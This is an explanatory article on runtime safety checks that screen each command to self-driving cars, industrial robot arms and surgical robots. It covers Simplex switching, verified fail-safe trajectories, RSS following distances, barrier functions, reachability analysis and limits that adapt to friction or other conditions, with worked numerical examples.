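# Real-time action checks in self-driving cars, industrial robots and surgical robots, and safety limits that adapt to changing conditions

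## How an action is checked before a machine carries it out

In self-driving cars, factory robot arms and surgical robots, software sends commands to motors and brakes many times a second. A runtime check examines each proposed action before the machine carries it out, and may let it pass, change it, block it or replace it with another. The proposals come from a primary controller, which can be a conventional planning program, a learned model or a human operator at a console.

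Engineers separate the check from the primary controller because the controller is usually much harder to verify. A planner for city driving has to weigh speed, comfort, route and the behaviour of everyone nearby. A vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a verbal instruction into robot movements, is a large neural network whose workings nobody can fully inspect. When it gives a movement a high probability, that reflects its training data and is no evidence that the movement is safe in the robot's current surroundings. The check only has to prevent a specified class of accidents. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), a review of the field, argues that in principle one team could design the check without knowing the task, while another designed the task software without worrying about safety. It adds that for most robots of practical interest, nobody can feasibly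 compute the ideal check, which would interfere only when necessary. Working checks are therefore compromises, and many interfere more than they need to.

### One control cycle

The cycle starts with sensors, such as cameras and laser scanners on a car or encoders that measure the angle of each joint in a robot arm. Software combines their readings into a state estimate, which describes the machine's position, speed and surroundings. The primary controller uses this estimate to work out an action. The runtime check examines the action, and the actuators (motors, brakes, steering) carry out whatever the check releases. The sensors then measure the result, and the cycle repeats. The control rate is the number of cycles per second, in hertz (Hz).

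*From Zero to High-Speed Racing* (2025) describes an autonomous racing car in which one module combines measurements from several sensors into a position and velocity, another plans a path that the car can physically follow, and a third turns the path into steering, throttle, brake and gear commands. A person at a remote base station monitors the car and can change settings such as its maximum target speed.

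Many robots run several control loops at different speeds. In *RL-100* (2025), a learned model sends commands to robot arms at 30 Hz. The UR5 arm's interface fills in intermediate points and executes them at 125 Hz, and the Franka Emika Panda's controller does the same at 1,000 Hz. Each model output therefore governs about four commands on the UR5 and about 33 on the Panda. A designer can check actions at either level. *Pre-VLA* (2026) checks the model's output, evaluating each "chunk", a short run of movements proposed together, before the robot executes any of them. A check on individual motor commands can use fresher measurements but has less information about what the movement is for.

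Every check also takes time, and a check in the path from sensor input to actuator output adds to the total delay, which *Approaching Current Challenges in Developing a Software Stack for Fully Autonomous Driving* (2025) calls end-to-end latency. According to *Keeping the Franka Emika Panda alive* (2026), an external computer must send the Panda robot arm one command every millisecond. If a command misses its cycle, the arm discards it and holds the last commanded acceleration. After 20 discarded commands in a row, the arm ends the session with an error. A slow check could therefore change how the arm moves even if it approves every command.

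### The possible decisions

*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Barak Or, 2026) lists five possible outcomes of a check: authorise the action, modify it, block it, fall back, or escalate to a human.

An authorised command goes through unchanged. To modify a command, the check replaces it with a safe one, usually the closest that satisfies every active constraint. For example, if the commanded speed is too high for the free space ahead, the check might keep the direction and reduce the speed. Engineers call a check that works this way a safety filter, though some use the term for any mechanism that overrides unsafe commands.

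When a check blocks an action, the primary controller has to choose another. *ROSClaw* (2026), a software layer between language models and robots, returns a refused action to the model so that it plans again. It also logs each attempt before allowing or refusing it, so refused attempts are available for later analysis. But refusing a command does not stop a machine that is already moving, such as a car, which keeps rolling if it receives no new command.

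When the check refuses a proposed action, the machine carries out a fallback instead, such as braking, holding position, or following a stored safe trajectory. A fallback should lead to a safe state, a condition in which the machine can remain without unacceptable risk. Standing still is the obvious candidate, and a machine can stop in several ways. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot systems, summarises the three stop categories of the machinery standard IEC 60204-1. Category 0 cuts power to the motors at once, category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts power, and category 2 stops it under control and leaves the power on. The choice matters because cutting power may release a load that the robot is carrying. Stopping can itself be unsafe for a legged robot, which may fall over if it freezes in mid-stride.

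Escalation means handing the decision to a person, who needs time to take over. Gao and colleagues note that if the handover takes longer than the remaining safety margin allows, the robot needs a safe way to wait. A human supervisor therefore cannot replace a fallback when danger is a fraction of a second away.

### What the check has to establish

According to Or's review, a check needs evidence on several points before an action goes ahead. The state estimate must be reliable enough for the action, which depends on the health of the sensors, the age of the data and whether anything blocks the view. The action must be physically feasible, given joint limits, payload and available braking. It must also be permitted in that location, since a movement that is fine in one part of a building may be forbidden in another. Or adds that investigators should be able to reconstruct the decision afterwards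 and, in the conclusion, that a fallback must be available.

A machine can be within every limit now and still be unable to avoid a later failure. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a drone that has hit nothing yet but is flying at an obstacle too fast to avoid it. They therefore distinguish the states that are not yet failures from the safe set, which contains only the states from which at least one allowed action keeps the machine safe from then on. A check that looks only for current violations would pass the drone's command. Some filters instead simulate the proposed command followed by the fallback, and release the command only if the fallback would still bring the machine to safety.

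All of these tests are vulnerable to common-cause failures, in which one fault disables both the planner and the check. If both rely on the same camera, a blinded camera disables both. Gao and colleagues give the example of an outdated state estimate that corrupts planning and filtering together, and they raise the same concern about shared power, memory and processor time.

### A warehouse robot that should not proceed

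Or works through a small example. A mobile robot in a warehouse aisle receives the instruction to move to a pallet, and its planner proposes to drive forward at 1.2 m/s. The check must compare the clear distance ahead with the distance that the robot needs to stop:

stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × braking deceleration) + margin

At 1.2 m/s, the robot covers 0.30 m during the 0.25 s delay between perception and control. Braking at 1.6 m/s² takes another 0.45 m, and a safety margin of 0.2 m brings the total to 0.95 m. Something now blocks part of the view, so the robot can count on only 0.8 m of clear space. The check must therefore not release the command unchanged, however sensible the movement is for the task. A safety filter could instead reduce the speed to 1.0 m/s, which requires about 0.76 m by the same formula, and let the robot continue.

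The example also shows how an accident could happen despite several layers of protection. Suppose the robot's map is out of date and shows the aisle as clear. A screen for harmful instructions passes the request because fetching a pallet is harmless. The low-level motor controller accepts the speed because it treats the map as valid input. Every component works as designed, and the robot drives into the obstacle. The review calls this a "silent failure", in which the system keeps running with high apparent confidence on a wrong picture of the world. Calculating the stopping distance does not help here unless something also checks whether the 0.8 m, or whatever figure the map supplies, is reliable.

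The paper's author, Or, is founder and chief executive of a company, STATE16, and wrote it under that affiliation. The paper is a literature review that proposes a vocabulary and some measures, and it reports no test of any check. The example's formula is ordinary mechanics and works well enough for a stationary obstacle, but it doesn't account for a moving one, such as a person who reduces the clearance by walking towards the robot.

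### Three machines side by side

Cars, factory arms and surgical robots share this cycle, but almost everything a designer puts into the check differs between them. In *An Open-Source Modular Benchmark for Diffusion-Based Motion Planning in Closed-Loop Autonomous Driving* (2026), a car's planner produced a new plan about ten times a second, with a budget of 100 milliseconds for each, in simulation with Autoware, an open-source self-driving system. Robot arms take commands more often. The FANUC LR Mate, an industrial arm used in *Task-Agnostic Adaptation for Safe Human-Robot Handover* (2022), requires position commands at 125 Hz, and the Panda arm runs at 1,000 Hz.

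The common type of surgical robot is controlled mainly by a surgeon, who sits at a console and moves two hand grips. Instruments inside the patient copy the motion on a smaller scale. *What Can Spatiotemporal Characteristics of Movements in RAMIS Tell Us?* (2017) used a research version of the da Vinci surgical system that scaled hand movements down by a factor of three, to mimic the fine setting of the clinical machine. The console can also include a simple permission check. *Haptic Guidance and Haptic Error Amplification* (2023), a training study with virtual instruments, used a da Vinci research console set up so that the instruments followed the user's hands only while the user held down a pedal.

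| | Self-driving car | Industrial robot arm | Surgical robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action | A steering, throttle and brake command that follows a planned path | A target position for the joints or the gripper | A small instrument movement copied from the surgeon's hand |
| Typical control rate | About 10 plans a second | 125 to 1,000 commands a second | Varies by system; the instrument must follow the hand without noticeable lag |
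| Main hazard | Collision at speed | Striking or trapping a worker | Cutting, tearing or squeezing tissue |
| Safe state | Stopped, clear of other traffic | Standing still, with the load secure and nobody trapped | Depends on the moment: holding still may be harmless in free space and harmful with tissue in the grip |
| Who supervises | A driver, a remote operator, or nobody continuously | Factory staff, seldom movement by movement | The surgeon, continuously |

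The three machines probably differ most in the row on safe states. An industrial arm in a fenced cell can usually stop whenever there is doubt, although this interrupts production. A car can also stop, but stopping in a motorway lane endangers the car and everyone behind it. A surgical robot may have no single fallback action that is always right.

Three engineering terms apply to all of these machines. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on protective control functions working correctly when needed, such as a function that stops a robot arm when someone opens the gate to its cell. Standards use integrity levels to grade how reliable such a function must be: SIL in IEC 61508, the general standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, ASIL in ISO 26262 for road vehicles, and PL in ISO 13849 for machinery. The operational design domain is the set of conditions, such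 as roads, weather and speeds, for which engineers designed an automated system. Hsu and colleagues stress that a safety guarantee covers only those conditions.

### Why a limit might have to adapt

The easiest way to make a limit safe is to fix it for the worst conditions the machine will ever meet, but this can make the machine useless. Hsu and colleagues observe that a robot that never moves avoids collisions in a static environment, and that some early systems came close to this. Robots meant to move among people had what researchers call the "freezing robot" problem, and prototype self-driving cars that could not find a safe enough gap to join a moderately busy highway took the off-ramp instead.

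Suppose that a wet floor halves the warehouse robot's available braking, to 0.8 m/s². By the warehouse formula, its stopping distance at 1.2 m/s then grows from 0.95 m to 1.40 m. With 1.0 m of clear aisle ahead, the same command is acceptable on a dry floor but dangerous on a wet one. A designer who wants a single fixed limit must base it on the wet floor, which holds the robot to about 0.95 m/s in that aisle even on dry days, when 1.25 m/s would be safe. Using the dry-floor limit in all conditions would allow the higher speed but would eventually cause a collision when the floor was wet.

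An adaptive limit changes its value or form during operation according to measured or estimated conditions. One version allows for uncertainty in the state estimate. The check tests an action against every state consistent with the evidence, not just the most likely one, and refuses the action if it would break a constraint in any of them. When fog or a blocked view widens the range of possible states, the limit tightens automatically. In another version, slow software interprets the situation and sets the bounds for a fast check. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, describes designs in which language models turn an instruction such as "stay away from the laptop" into a minimum distance at about 1 Hz, while a simple filter enforces the current bounds at about 100 Hz. The filter therefore checks about a hundred commands between updates. If a person steps into the workspace just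 after an update, those commands may be checked against a bound that no longer fits.

That is one way to create a loophole, in which a hazardous action passes the check because the limit was loosened although the hazard had not fallen. A wrong measurement can also create one. If the warehouse robot's software mistakes the wet floor for a dry one, the check allows the 1.2 m/s command with 1.0 m of clearance, and the robot reaches the obstacle still moving at a little under 0.6 m/s. The opposite mistake causes a false intervention, in which the check refuses a safe action or triggers an emergency action in its place. In a warehouse this mostly causes delay, but a car that brakes hard unnecessarily may cause a collision behind it.

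Or proposes measuring the two errors separately, by the share of unsafe proposals on which the check intervenes and the share of safe proposals that it interrupts. A third measure counts only the interventions on unsafe proposals that come before the machine is physically committed to the movement. A check that refuses every proposal gets a perfect score on the first measure and the worst possible score on the second. For an adaptive limit, it would make sense to calculate these figures separately for each condition, because a robot that spends most of its time on dry floors could have an excellent average and still fail whenever the floor is wet.

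## What can be proved about a check with fixed limits

Proofs about runtime checks show that the primary controller cannot bring the machine into a forbidden state, whatever it proposes, as long as certain assumptions about the machine and its surroundings hold. Engineers want such proofs because testing alone takes a very long time to give similar confidence. Pek, Koschi and Althoff, in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, cite an estimate that self-driving cars would have to cover 440 million km to show with 95% confidence that they drive better than people. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would need 12.5 years, and would have to start again after each major change to the software. The prototype modules of their check come to only a few thousand lines of code, which a team can verify once and keep while the planner changes.

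In the designs below, the rule and its parameters, such as the assumed braking strength, stay the same while the machine operates. The rule can still allow a higher speed when there is more room ahead.

### Switching to a simpler controller

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and others developed in the 1990s, pairs a complex controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple, verified one. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with a sorting program. Suppose a team has a fast sorting program it cannot prove correct and a slow one it can. The team lets the fast program reorder the items but not add, delete or change any, then quickly checks whether the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The output is always correct and usually arrives quickly.

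A steering command is harder to judge than a sorted list, because there may be no way to tell whether it is correct. Sha therefore checks only whether the machine would still be within the range that the simple controller can handle afterwards. The system rejects a command that might take the machine outside that range and accepts any other, even if it can't be shown to be correct. His real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is new and complex, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747 that have been in service for more than 25 years. The unverifiable component can also be a person. After major surgery, a patient may press a button for more morphine, and the pump has to remain safe however often the patient presses it.

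*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines admissible and recoverable states. A state is admissible if it satisfies the safety constraints and operating limits. It is recoverable if the simple controller, starting from that state, keeps the machine in recoverable states from then on. Every recoverable state is also admissible, so the recoverable states form a safe set for that controller.

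In each control cycle, a decision module reads the state and the complex controller's command. If the next state would be recoverable, the module releases the command; otherwise, it hands control to the simple controller. A common shortcut is to shrink the recoverable region by a margin and switch as soon as the machine leaves the smaller region. The margin equals the state's maximum rate of change multiplied by the length of a cycle. For a robot that moves at no more than 1.2 m/s and runs ten checks a second, the margin on distance would be 12 cm.

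The safety proof assumes that the machine starts in a recoverable state. In every cycle, either the decision module has established that the next state will be recoverable, or the simple controller is in charge and, by definition, keeps the state recoverable. The machine therefore never enters an inadmissible state. The proof doesn't depend on the quality of the complex controller, so the design suits learned models.

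The simple controller can be a fixed manoeuvre. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), a tutorial, gives the example of Auto GCAS, which uses a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre to keep aircraft from flying into the ground. Finding the recoverable region is harder. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) sorts the existing methods into three groups. Some designers derive an algebraic switching condition in advance, some store an approximate region, and some have the machine work out the proof while it is running. Designers must trade computing effort during operation against caution, since a rough approximation of the region makes the system switch more often than necessary.

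Switching back to the complex controller also needs a rule, because switching rapidly between two controllers can make the machine unstable even if each controller is stable on its own. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) therefore uses a dwell time, a minimum period for which the simple controller must run so that the machine settles before the complex controller returns.

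The proof also depends on the computer running correctly and on time. According to *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017), the guarantee holds only if the safety controller and the decision module run correctly in every cycle, so it no longer holds if an operating-system crash stops either of them. De Niza, Andersson and Moreno, in *Safety Enforcement for the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, handle late commands with a small piece of verified code that runs just before the deadline and issues a default safe command. They tested this on a small drone that had to stay inside a virtual fence, with hovering as the default. In their laboratory, the check itself was sometimes late because it used a general-purpose logic solver, and they never obtained a guaranteed maximum running time for that solver. When the check was late, the default command kept the drone inside the fence.

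Some designs do not require a verified simple controller. They check whole sequences of commands as they arrive, and return to a stored safe sequence if the check does not finish in time. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) prove in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that checks during operation can replace advance proof of the simple controller's safety. In one of their case studies, neural networks provably prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft, although the networks occasionally issued unsafe commands.

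### Keeping a verified stop in reserve

Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020) apply the same idea to city traffic in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*. They aim for what they call legal safety, meaning that the self-driving car never causes an accident as long as other road users obey traffic rules. The check therefore has to allow for everything other road users may legally do, whereas an ordinary planner only plans around what they will most likely do.

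Pek, Koschi and Althoff describe the cycle. Software uses the measured positions and speeds of nearby road users, allowing for measurement error, to compute everywhere each of them could legally be at each future moment. It then takes the first part of the planner's intended path and adds a fail-safe trajectory, such as braking to a standstill or swerving onto the shoulder. Next it calculates the area the car might cover while following this combined path, allowing for sensor noise and imperfect steering. If that area never overlaps with the places where others could be, the path is verified and the car may follow it.

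Only the first part of the intended path needs to pass the check. The regions that other road users could reach stay small for a second or so, but over a long horizon they grow until they cover the whole road, and the check would refuse nearly every path. In Pek and Althoff, *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, the fail-safe trajectory leaves the intended path at the last point from which a collision-free escape is guaranteed to exist, so that the check intervenes as late as possible.

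A fail-safe trajectory can be free of collisions for five seconds and still end with the car travelling at 50 km/h two metres behind a stationary lorry. Pek and Althoff therefore require the trajectory to end in a state from which the car can stay collision-free indefinitely. They cannot compute all such states in traffic, so they use a conservative subset of them. The car must be far enough behind the vehicle ahead either to stop if that vehicle brakes as hard as it can, or to swerve into the next lane.

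The safety argument is a proof by induction, which shows that the car is safe at the start and that safety in one planning cycle carries over to the next:

1. At the start, the car is standing still. If the check can verify the first proposed path, the car sets off. If it cannot, the car stays where it is.
2. Suppose that in some later cycle the car is following a verified path, with its fail-safe trajectory attached. The planner proposes a new path for the next cycle.
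3. If the check verifies the new path, the car follows it, and again has a verified fail-safe trajectory in reserve.
4. If the check cannot verify the new path, the car continues on the old one, including the fail-safe trajectory at its end. The check has already tested that trajectory against every legal movement of the others, so it covers whatever they have legally done since.

The argument holds even in cycles where the check fails to verify a new trajectory or gives no answer. In Pek, Koschi and Althoff's design, the last verified trajectory is stored in a redundant memory, so the car can still follow it if the computer running the check fails. During a fail-safe manoeuvre, the car can return to normal driving as soon as the check verifies a new trajectory.

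The proof assumes that other vehicles drive legally, meaning that they don't exceed a set acceleration, don't reverse in their lane, don't accelerate beyond a set speed and don't move into a lane with oncoming traffic. If a driver breaks one of these rules, the software drops that assumption for that driver. But the trajectory then in reserve dates from before the violation, so the induction does not cover the moment when the rule is broken. Pek and Althoff also leave out vehicles behind the car in its current lane, because the law requires them to keep their distance. This means that a car that makes a sudden fail-safe stop and is hit from behind still meets the definition of legal safety.

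The numerical assumptions matter as much as the legal ones. Pek, Koschi and Althoff limited pedestrians' acceleration to 0.6 m/s² in their two test scenarios. At that rate, a person standing at the kerb would take more than two seconds to reach a normal walking speed of 1.4 m/s, and people can accelerate faster. A higher limit would enlarge the area the pedestrian might occupy and make the car stop more often.

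Pek, Manzinger and colleagues tested the method on critical situations recorded in real traffic. The car carried out only safe trajectories, even when its planner ignored other road users altogether. Pek's *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* (2020) also reports more than a hundred tests with a BMW 7-series. These results are good evidence that the software does what the proof requires. How often drivers and pedestrians on public roads stay within the assumed limits has to be measured separately.

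### A following distance with a proof

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which researchers at Mobileye and Intel introduced in 2017, also relies on assumptions about other drivers, but reduces each traffic situation to a formula. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes each rule as a condition paired with a "proper response". The car can test the condition immediately from current positions and speeds. The proper response is a way of driving that avoids a collision if it begins while the condition still holds.

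For one car following another in a single lane, the condition is that the gap exceeds

minimum gap = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² ÷ (2b₁) − v₂² ÷ (2b₂)

or zero, if the formula gives a negative number. Here v₁ is the speed of the rear car and v₂ that of the front car. The response time ρ is the longest time the rear car may take to start braking, and a is the most it could accelerate in that time. The rear car then brakes at b₁, a comfortable rate, while the front car may brake at up to b₂, an emergency rate.

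Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) when the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car accelerates at 3 m/s² during its response time of 0.5 s, then brakes at 4 m/s². It covers 10.4 m and reaches 21.5 m/s before braking, then needs another 57.8 m to stop. The front car stops in 25 m, so the minimum gap is about 43 m.

The proof covers the worst case, in which the rear car accelerates as hard as possible until its response begins and the front car brakes as hard as possible throughout. Because the rear car brakes less sharply than the front car, the gap is smallest either at the beginning or when the rear car stops. The formula guarantees that the gap is positive at both moments, so it is always positive.

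Most of the 43 m comes from letting the rear car brake gently. At 7 m/s² instead of 4, the formula would give about 18 m. The safe distance that Pek and Althoff use assumes full braking and no acceleration during the reaction time. With both cars able to brake at 8 m/s² and the same 0.5 s delay, it comes to 10 m. Each distance is proved safe under its own assumptions, and the distances differ only because the assumptions do. The longer gap leaves some margin if an assumption fails. For example, RSS assumes that the front car won't hit an obstacle and stop instantly. If it does, the rear car needs 68 m to stop at its comfortable rate, but by braking at 8 m/s² it could stop in about 39 m, within the 43 m gap.

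Pek and Althoff object that RSS cannot give strong guarantees because it assumes that other road users follow common-sense rules, such as not cutting in recklessly, and they may not. Their own method also starts by assuming lawful behaviour, but it computes every movement that its rules permit and relaxes the rules for a driver who breaks one. Hasuo accepts that RSS cannot prevent every accident, but argues that some assumption is unavoidable, since a car surrounded by others that all close in on it cannot avoid a collision. After an accident, its principles can help establish who is liable.

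He also acknowledges that each rule needs a separate proof for its traffic situation, and that the number of situations is huge. He suggests putting the rules into a Simplex architecture, where the decision module tests the conditions and the simple controller carries out the proper response. If nobody has written a rule for a situation, the complex controller handles it as well as it can, without a guarantee.

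### Slowing down gradually with a barrier function

A control barrier function allows a gentler correction than a decision module, which switches abruptly between controllers. It is a formula, usually written h, that is positive when the machine has safety margin left and zero at the edge of the safe set. The check requires that h never falls faster than a rate proportional to its current value, so the less margin remains, the more slowly the machine may use it up. Hsu and colleagues give the general condition, and one example is a car approaching a fixed obstacle.

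Let d be the distance to the obstacle, v the car's speed and b its strongest braking. The car needs v²/(2b) to stop, so the spare distance is

h = d − v²/(2b)

The distance d shrinks at the rate v. If the car accelerates at a, its stopping distance grows at the rate va/b. The spare distance therefore changes at the rate −v − va/b. The condition is that this rate is never below −αh, where α is a positive constant that the designer chooses:

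−v − va/b ≥ −αh

Solving for the acceleration of a moving car gives

a ≤ b(αh/v − 1)

A car travelling at 10 m/s that can brake at up to 5 m/s² has a stopping distance of 10 m. If α = 1 per second and the gap is 30 m, h is 20 m and the car may accelerate at up to 5 m/s². If the gap is 12 m, h is 2 m and the car must brake at 4 m/s² or harder. When the planner outputs a command to accelerate at 2 m/s², the check allows it in the first case and replaces it with braking at 4 m/s² in the second.

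When h reaches zero, the limit is −b, which is the car's full braking. While the car is in the safe set, the required braking therefore never exceeds what the brakes can deliver, which makes h a valid barrier function. If the car satisfies the condition continuously, h shrinks no faster than exponentially and cannot become negative. A larger α lets the car approach faster and brake later. With α = 2, the 12 m gap would require braking at only 3 m/s².

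A machine with several motors can usually satisfy the condition in many ways. The check then acts as a safety filter and picks the permitted command closest to the one requested. For machines whose rate of motion depends linearly on the command, finding that command is a quadratic program, a kind of optimisation problem with efficient solution methods.

A real controller holds each command for a short time, whereas the condition assumes continuous control. Suppose the car is standing 2 cm from a wall and the check runs ten times a second. At a standstill, h is momentarily constant whatever the acceleration, so the condition permits any command. If the planner commands 5 m/s² towards the wall, the car would travel 2.5 cm before the next check, so it hits the wall first. Hsu and colleagues note that their proof for barrier functions neglects this error between cycles, and that practical versions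 usually add a small margin.

Finding a suitable h is the harder problem. For a car and a wall, it follows from school mechanics, but there is no general method for a walking robot or several robots moving around each other. Hsu and colleagues find that existing methods tend to work only for restricted classes of machines and scale poorly. A minimum distance alone is not enough, because a formula that ignores speed or braking strength can require a correction that the machine cannot make.

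### Computing the safe set in advance

Reachability analysis is a general method for computing the largest possible safe set before the machine goes into service, but it requires a lot of computation. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, the version Hsu and colleagues describe, treats safety as a game between a controller that acts to avoid failure and a disturbance, such as wind or modelling error, that acts to cause it.

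The calculation divides the possible states into a grid and works backwards in time. It first marks every state that is already a failure. Then it marks every state from which, whichever available command is given, some disturbance could push the machine into a marked state. It repeats this step until there are no more states to mark. The unmarked states form the safe set. For the car and the obstacle, a state consists of a gap and a speed. A car travelling at 10 m/s with a gap of 9 m has not yet collided, but it needs 10 m to stop, so the calculation eventually marks that state. The boundary of the safe set is the line where h = 0.

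In practice the computer stores a number for each state, the value V, instead of a mark. If g(x) is the distance from failure in state x, the backward step is

Vₖ(x) = the smaller of g(x) and maxᵤ min_d Vₖ₊₁(f(x, u, d))

where f gives the next state after command u and disturbance d (here d no longer means distance). The value V is thus the closest that the machine would come to failure if the controller did its best and the disturbance did its worst. States with a value of zero or more are safe. During operation, the check looks up the value of the state to which a proposed command could lead. If the value could become negative, it substitutes the safest command, which the same calculation supplies.

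If its assumptions hold, this check is ideal because it overrides only commands that would take the machine out of the largest safe set. But if a planner keeps commanding motion towards the set's boundary, control switches back and forth between the planner and the safe command, and the machine may judder. Where V is smooth enough, using it as a barrier function combines the large safe set with gradual correction.

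The method needs so much computation because its grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 points for each variable, two variables need 10,000 cells, four need 100 million, and six need a trillion. At four bytes per cell, the six-variable grid would fill four terabytes, and the computer has to search over commands and disturbances in every cell at every step. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six continuous variables. A robot arm with seven joints has fourteen, an angle and a speed for each joint, and including a person walking nearby would add more.

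Engineers avoid this problem by splitting the machine into smaller parts, or by training a neural network to estimate V. A check that relies on such a network has no guarantee. Engineers can instead use the network only to generate a fallback, then simulate that fallback during operation, including the worst disturbances, before releasing the planner's command. This restores the proof for each command that passes, but makes the check more conservative.

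### What the designs share

Hsu and colleagues show that all of these checks have the same three parts: a fallback, a monitor that tests each proposal, and a rule for intervening.

| | What the check tests | Fallback | If the test fails | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | Whether the next state is recoverable | A simple verified controller | Control passes to the simple controller | Finding the recoverable region |
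| Fail-safe trajectories | Whether a verified safe ending follows the new path | The last verified trajectory | The car continues on the last verified trajectory | Predicting other road users |
| Barrier function | Whether the margin h shrinks slowly enough | The command that raises h most, such as full braking | The check changes the command as little as possible | Finding a valid h |
| Reachability | Whether the next state has a value of zero or more | The safest command for each state | The check substitutes the safest command | Size of the grid |

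Their general theorem requires two properties. First, the monitor may accept a command only if the fallback would keep the machine safe afterwards, despite any disturbance within the assumed bounds. Second, whenever the monitor would accept the fallback, the intervention rule must ensure that the machine carries out only commands the monitor accepts. If both hold and the machine starts in a state where the monitor accepts the fallback, the machine stays safe with any primary controller. The proof generalizes the induction used for the fail-safe car.

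The check only has to keep the fallback available, and the machine may never carry it out. How much freedom the planner gets therefore depends heavily on how good the fallback is. A car that can both brake and swerve, for example, may safely drive closer to others than one that can only brake. The proofs don't apply where no fallback is reliably safe, which may be the case for a surgical robot gripping tissue.

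### When the assumptions fail

All the proofs assume that a model predicts how the machine responds to commands, that disturbances stay within known bounds, that the state estimate is correct, and that the actuators have enough force to carry out the fallback. Any of these assumptions can fail in practice. Suppose the brakes in the barrier-function example deliver 4 m/s² instead of 5. At 10 m/s and 12 m from the obstacle, the check calculates that the car can stop with 2 m to spare, but the car now needs 12.5 m. The check requires braking at 4 m/s², which is the most the brakes can deliver, and the car still hits the obstacle.

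Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018) object in *RSimplex* that the recoverable region in Simplex, which Sha helped to create, depends on a stored model of the machine, and that physical damage can invalidate this model. In their example, a cart is balancing a pole when damage to its wheels increases friction. The simple controller then has to manage a machine it wasn't designed for, and the decision module switches controllers at the wrong boundary.

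Perception errors are probably more serious for machines that move among people. Most of the theory that Hsu and colleagues review assumes that the machine knows its state perfectly. Pek and Althoff assume their car detects every obstacle as soon as it enters the field of view. If the sensors miss a pedestrian, the software predicts no movement for that person, and the check may verify a path through them. Hasuo lists perception errors among the open problems of RSS.

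Designers reply that a guarantee is meant to hold only within the operational design domain, the conditions the machine is designed to operate in. Hsu and colleagues argue that critics who complain of an impossible demand for "absolute safety" overlook this. The reply is logically correct, but someone must still show that the machine stays within those conditions. The proof makes that task smaller, because engineers can concentrate on measurable quantities such as braking strength, delay and detection range instead of testing every plan that a neural network might produce.

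Another reply is to assume less. The check can allow for a range of braking strengths and position errors and require safety in the worst combination. If the true gap may be 1 m shorter than the measured 12 m, and braking may be anywhere between 4 and 5 m/s², the highest speed from which the car is guaranteed to stop in time falls from about 11 m/s to 9.4 m/s. For missing information, Hsu and colleagues describe a robot in an unmapped building that treats space as available only once it has positively identified it as free, and makes a movement only if it could still stop inside that space afterwards. The proof no longer needs a complete map, but it still requires that nothing else in the building moves and that the robot never mistakes an obstacle for free space.

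Wang and colleagues add a monitor that estimates how far the machine's behaviour departs from the model. When the estimate exceeds a threshold, control passes to a simple controller built to tolerate such changes. They prove that this design handles a class of physical failures together with software faults in the complex controller. The proof assumes that the designer knows how large the changes can be, that a minimum time passes between failures, and that no sensor or actuator fails.

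## What can be proved when the limits change while the machine is moving

The proofs for fixed limits show that if a machine is safe in one control cycle, the check can keep it safe in the next. This reasoning can fail when the limit changes between cycles, because a machine that was safe under the old limit may already be outside the safe set of the new one, which leaves the check with no safe command to choose.

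### A sudden loss of grip

The grip between tyres and road limits a car's deceleration on level ground to μg, where μ is the coefficient of friction and g is 9.81 m/s². Excluding reaction time, the stopping distance is v² ÷ (2μg). At 25 m/s (90 km/h), a car needs about 40 m on a dry road with μ = 0.8 and about 80 m on a slippery one with μ = 0.4.

Suppose the car has 55 m of clear road in front of a stationary obstacle when friction drops from 0.8 to 0.4. Before the drop it could have stopped with 15 m to spare, but now it needs 25 m more road than it has. Even with full braking, it hits the obstacle at about 14 m/s. Updating the safety limit correctly and immediately does not prevent the crash. A barrier-function filter with α = 1 per second that used the new friction value immediately would command braking at 7.8 m/s², which is twice what the tyres can deliver.

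To stop within 55 m after the friction coefficient drops to 0.4, the car must be travelling at no more than √(2 × 0.4 × 9.81 × 55), or about 21 m/s, when the drop happens. If friction can drop at any moment without warning, the check must hold the car to 21 m/s on the dry road too, so the limit no longer adapts to conditions.

A warning changes this. Suppose the car knows that the slippery stretch begins s metres ahead. If it brakes as hard as it can on both surfaces, it stops in time provided that

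25² ≤ 2 × 9.81 × (0.8s + 0.4(55 − s))

which requires s to be at least 25 m. The braking car covers that distance in about 1.2 s. So a check may allow 25 m/s here only if it can count on 25 m of dry road.

Liu and Ozay (2019) include such warnings in a proof in *Safety Control with Preview Automaton*. They model a machine that outside conditions switch between modes, such as ranges of road gradient. The designer specifies how much warning the sensors give before each possible change and the shortest time each mode lasts. An algorithm computes the largest set of states from which some controller can keep the machine safe through every permitted sequence of changes. In their smallest example, the machine has to be in one position during mode 1 and another during mode 2. No starting position is safe without warning, but one step's warning lets the machine move across just before the mode changes,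 so each mode has a safe starting position.

They also prove that the guarantee depends only on the shortest possible warning. A camera that usually detects a wet patch 100 m ahead, but sometimes not until the car is on it, adds nothing to the guarantee, even if it helps on most days.

### Choosing among preset conditions

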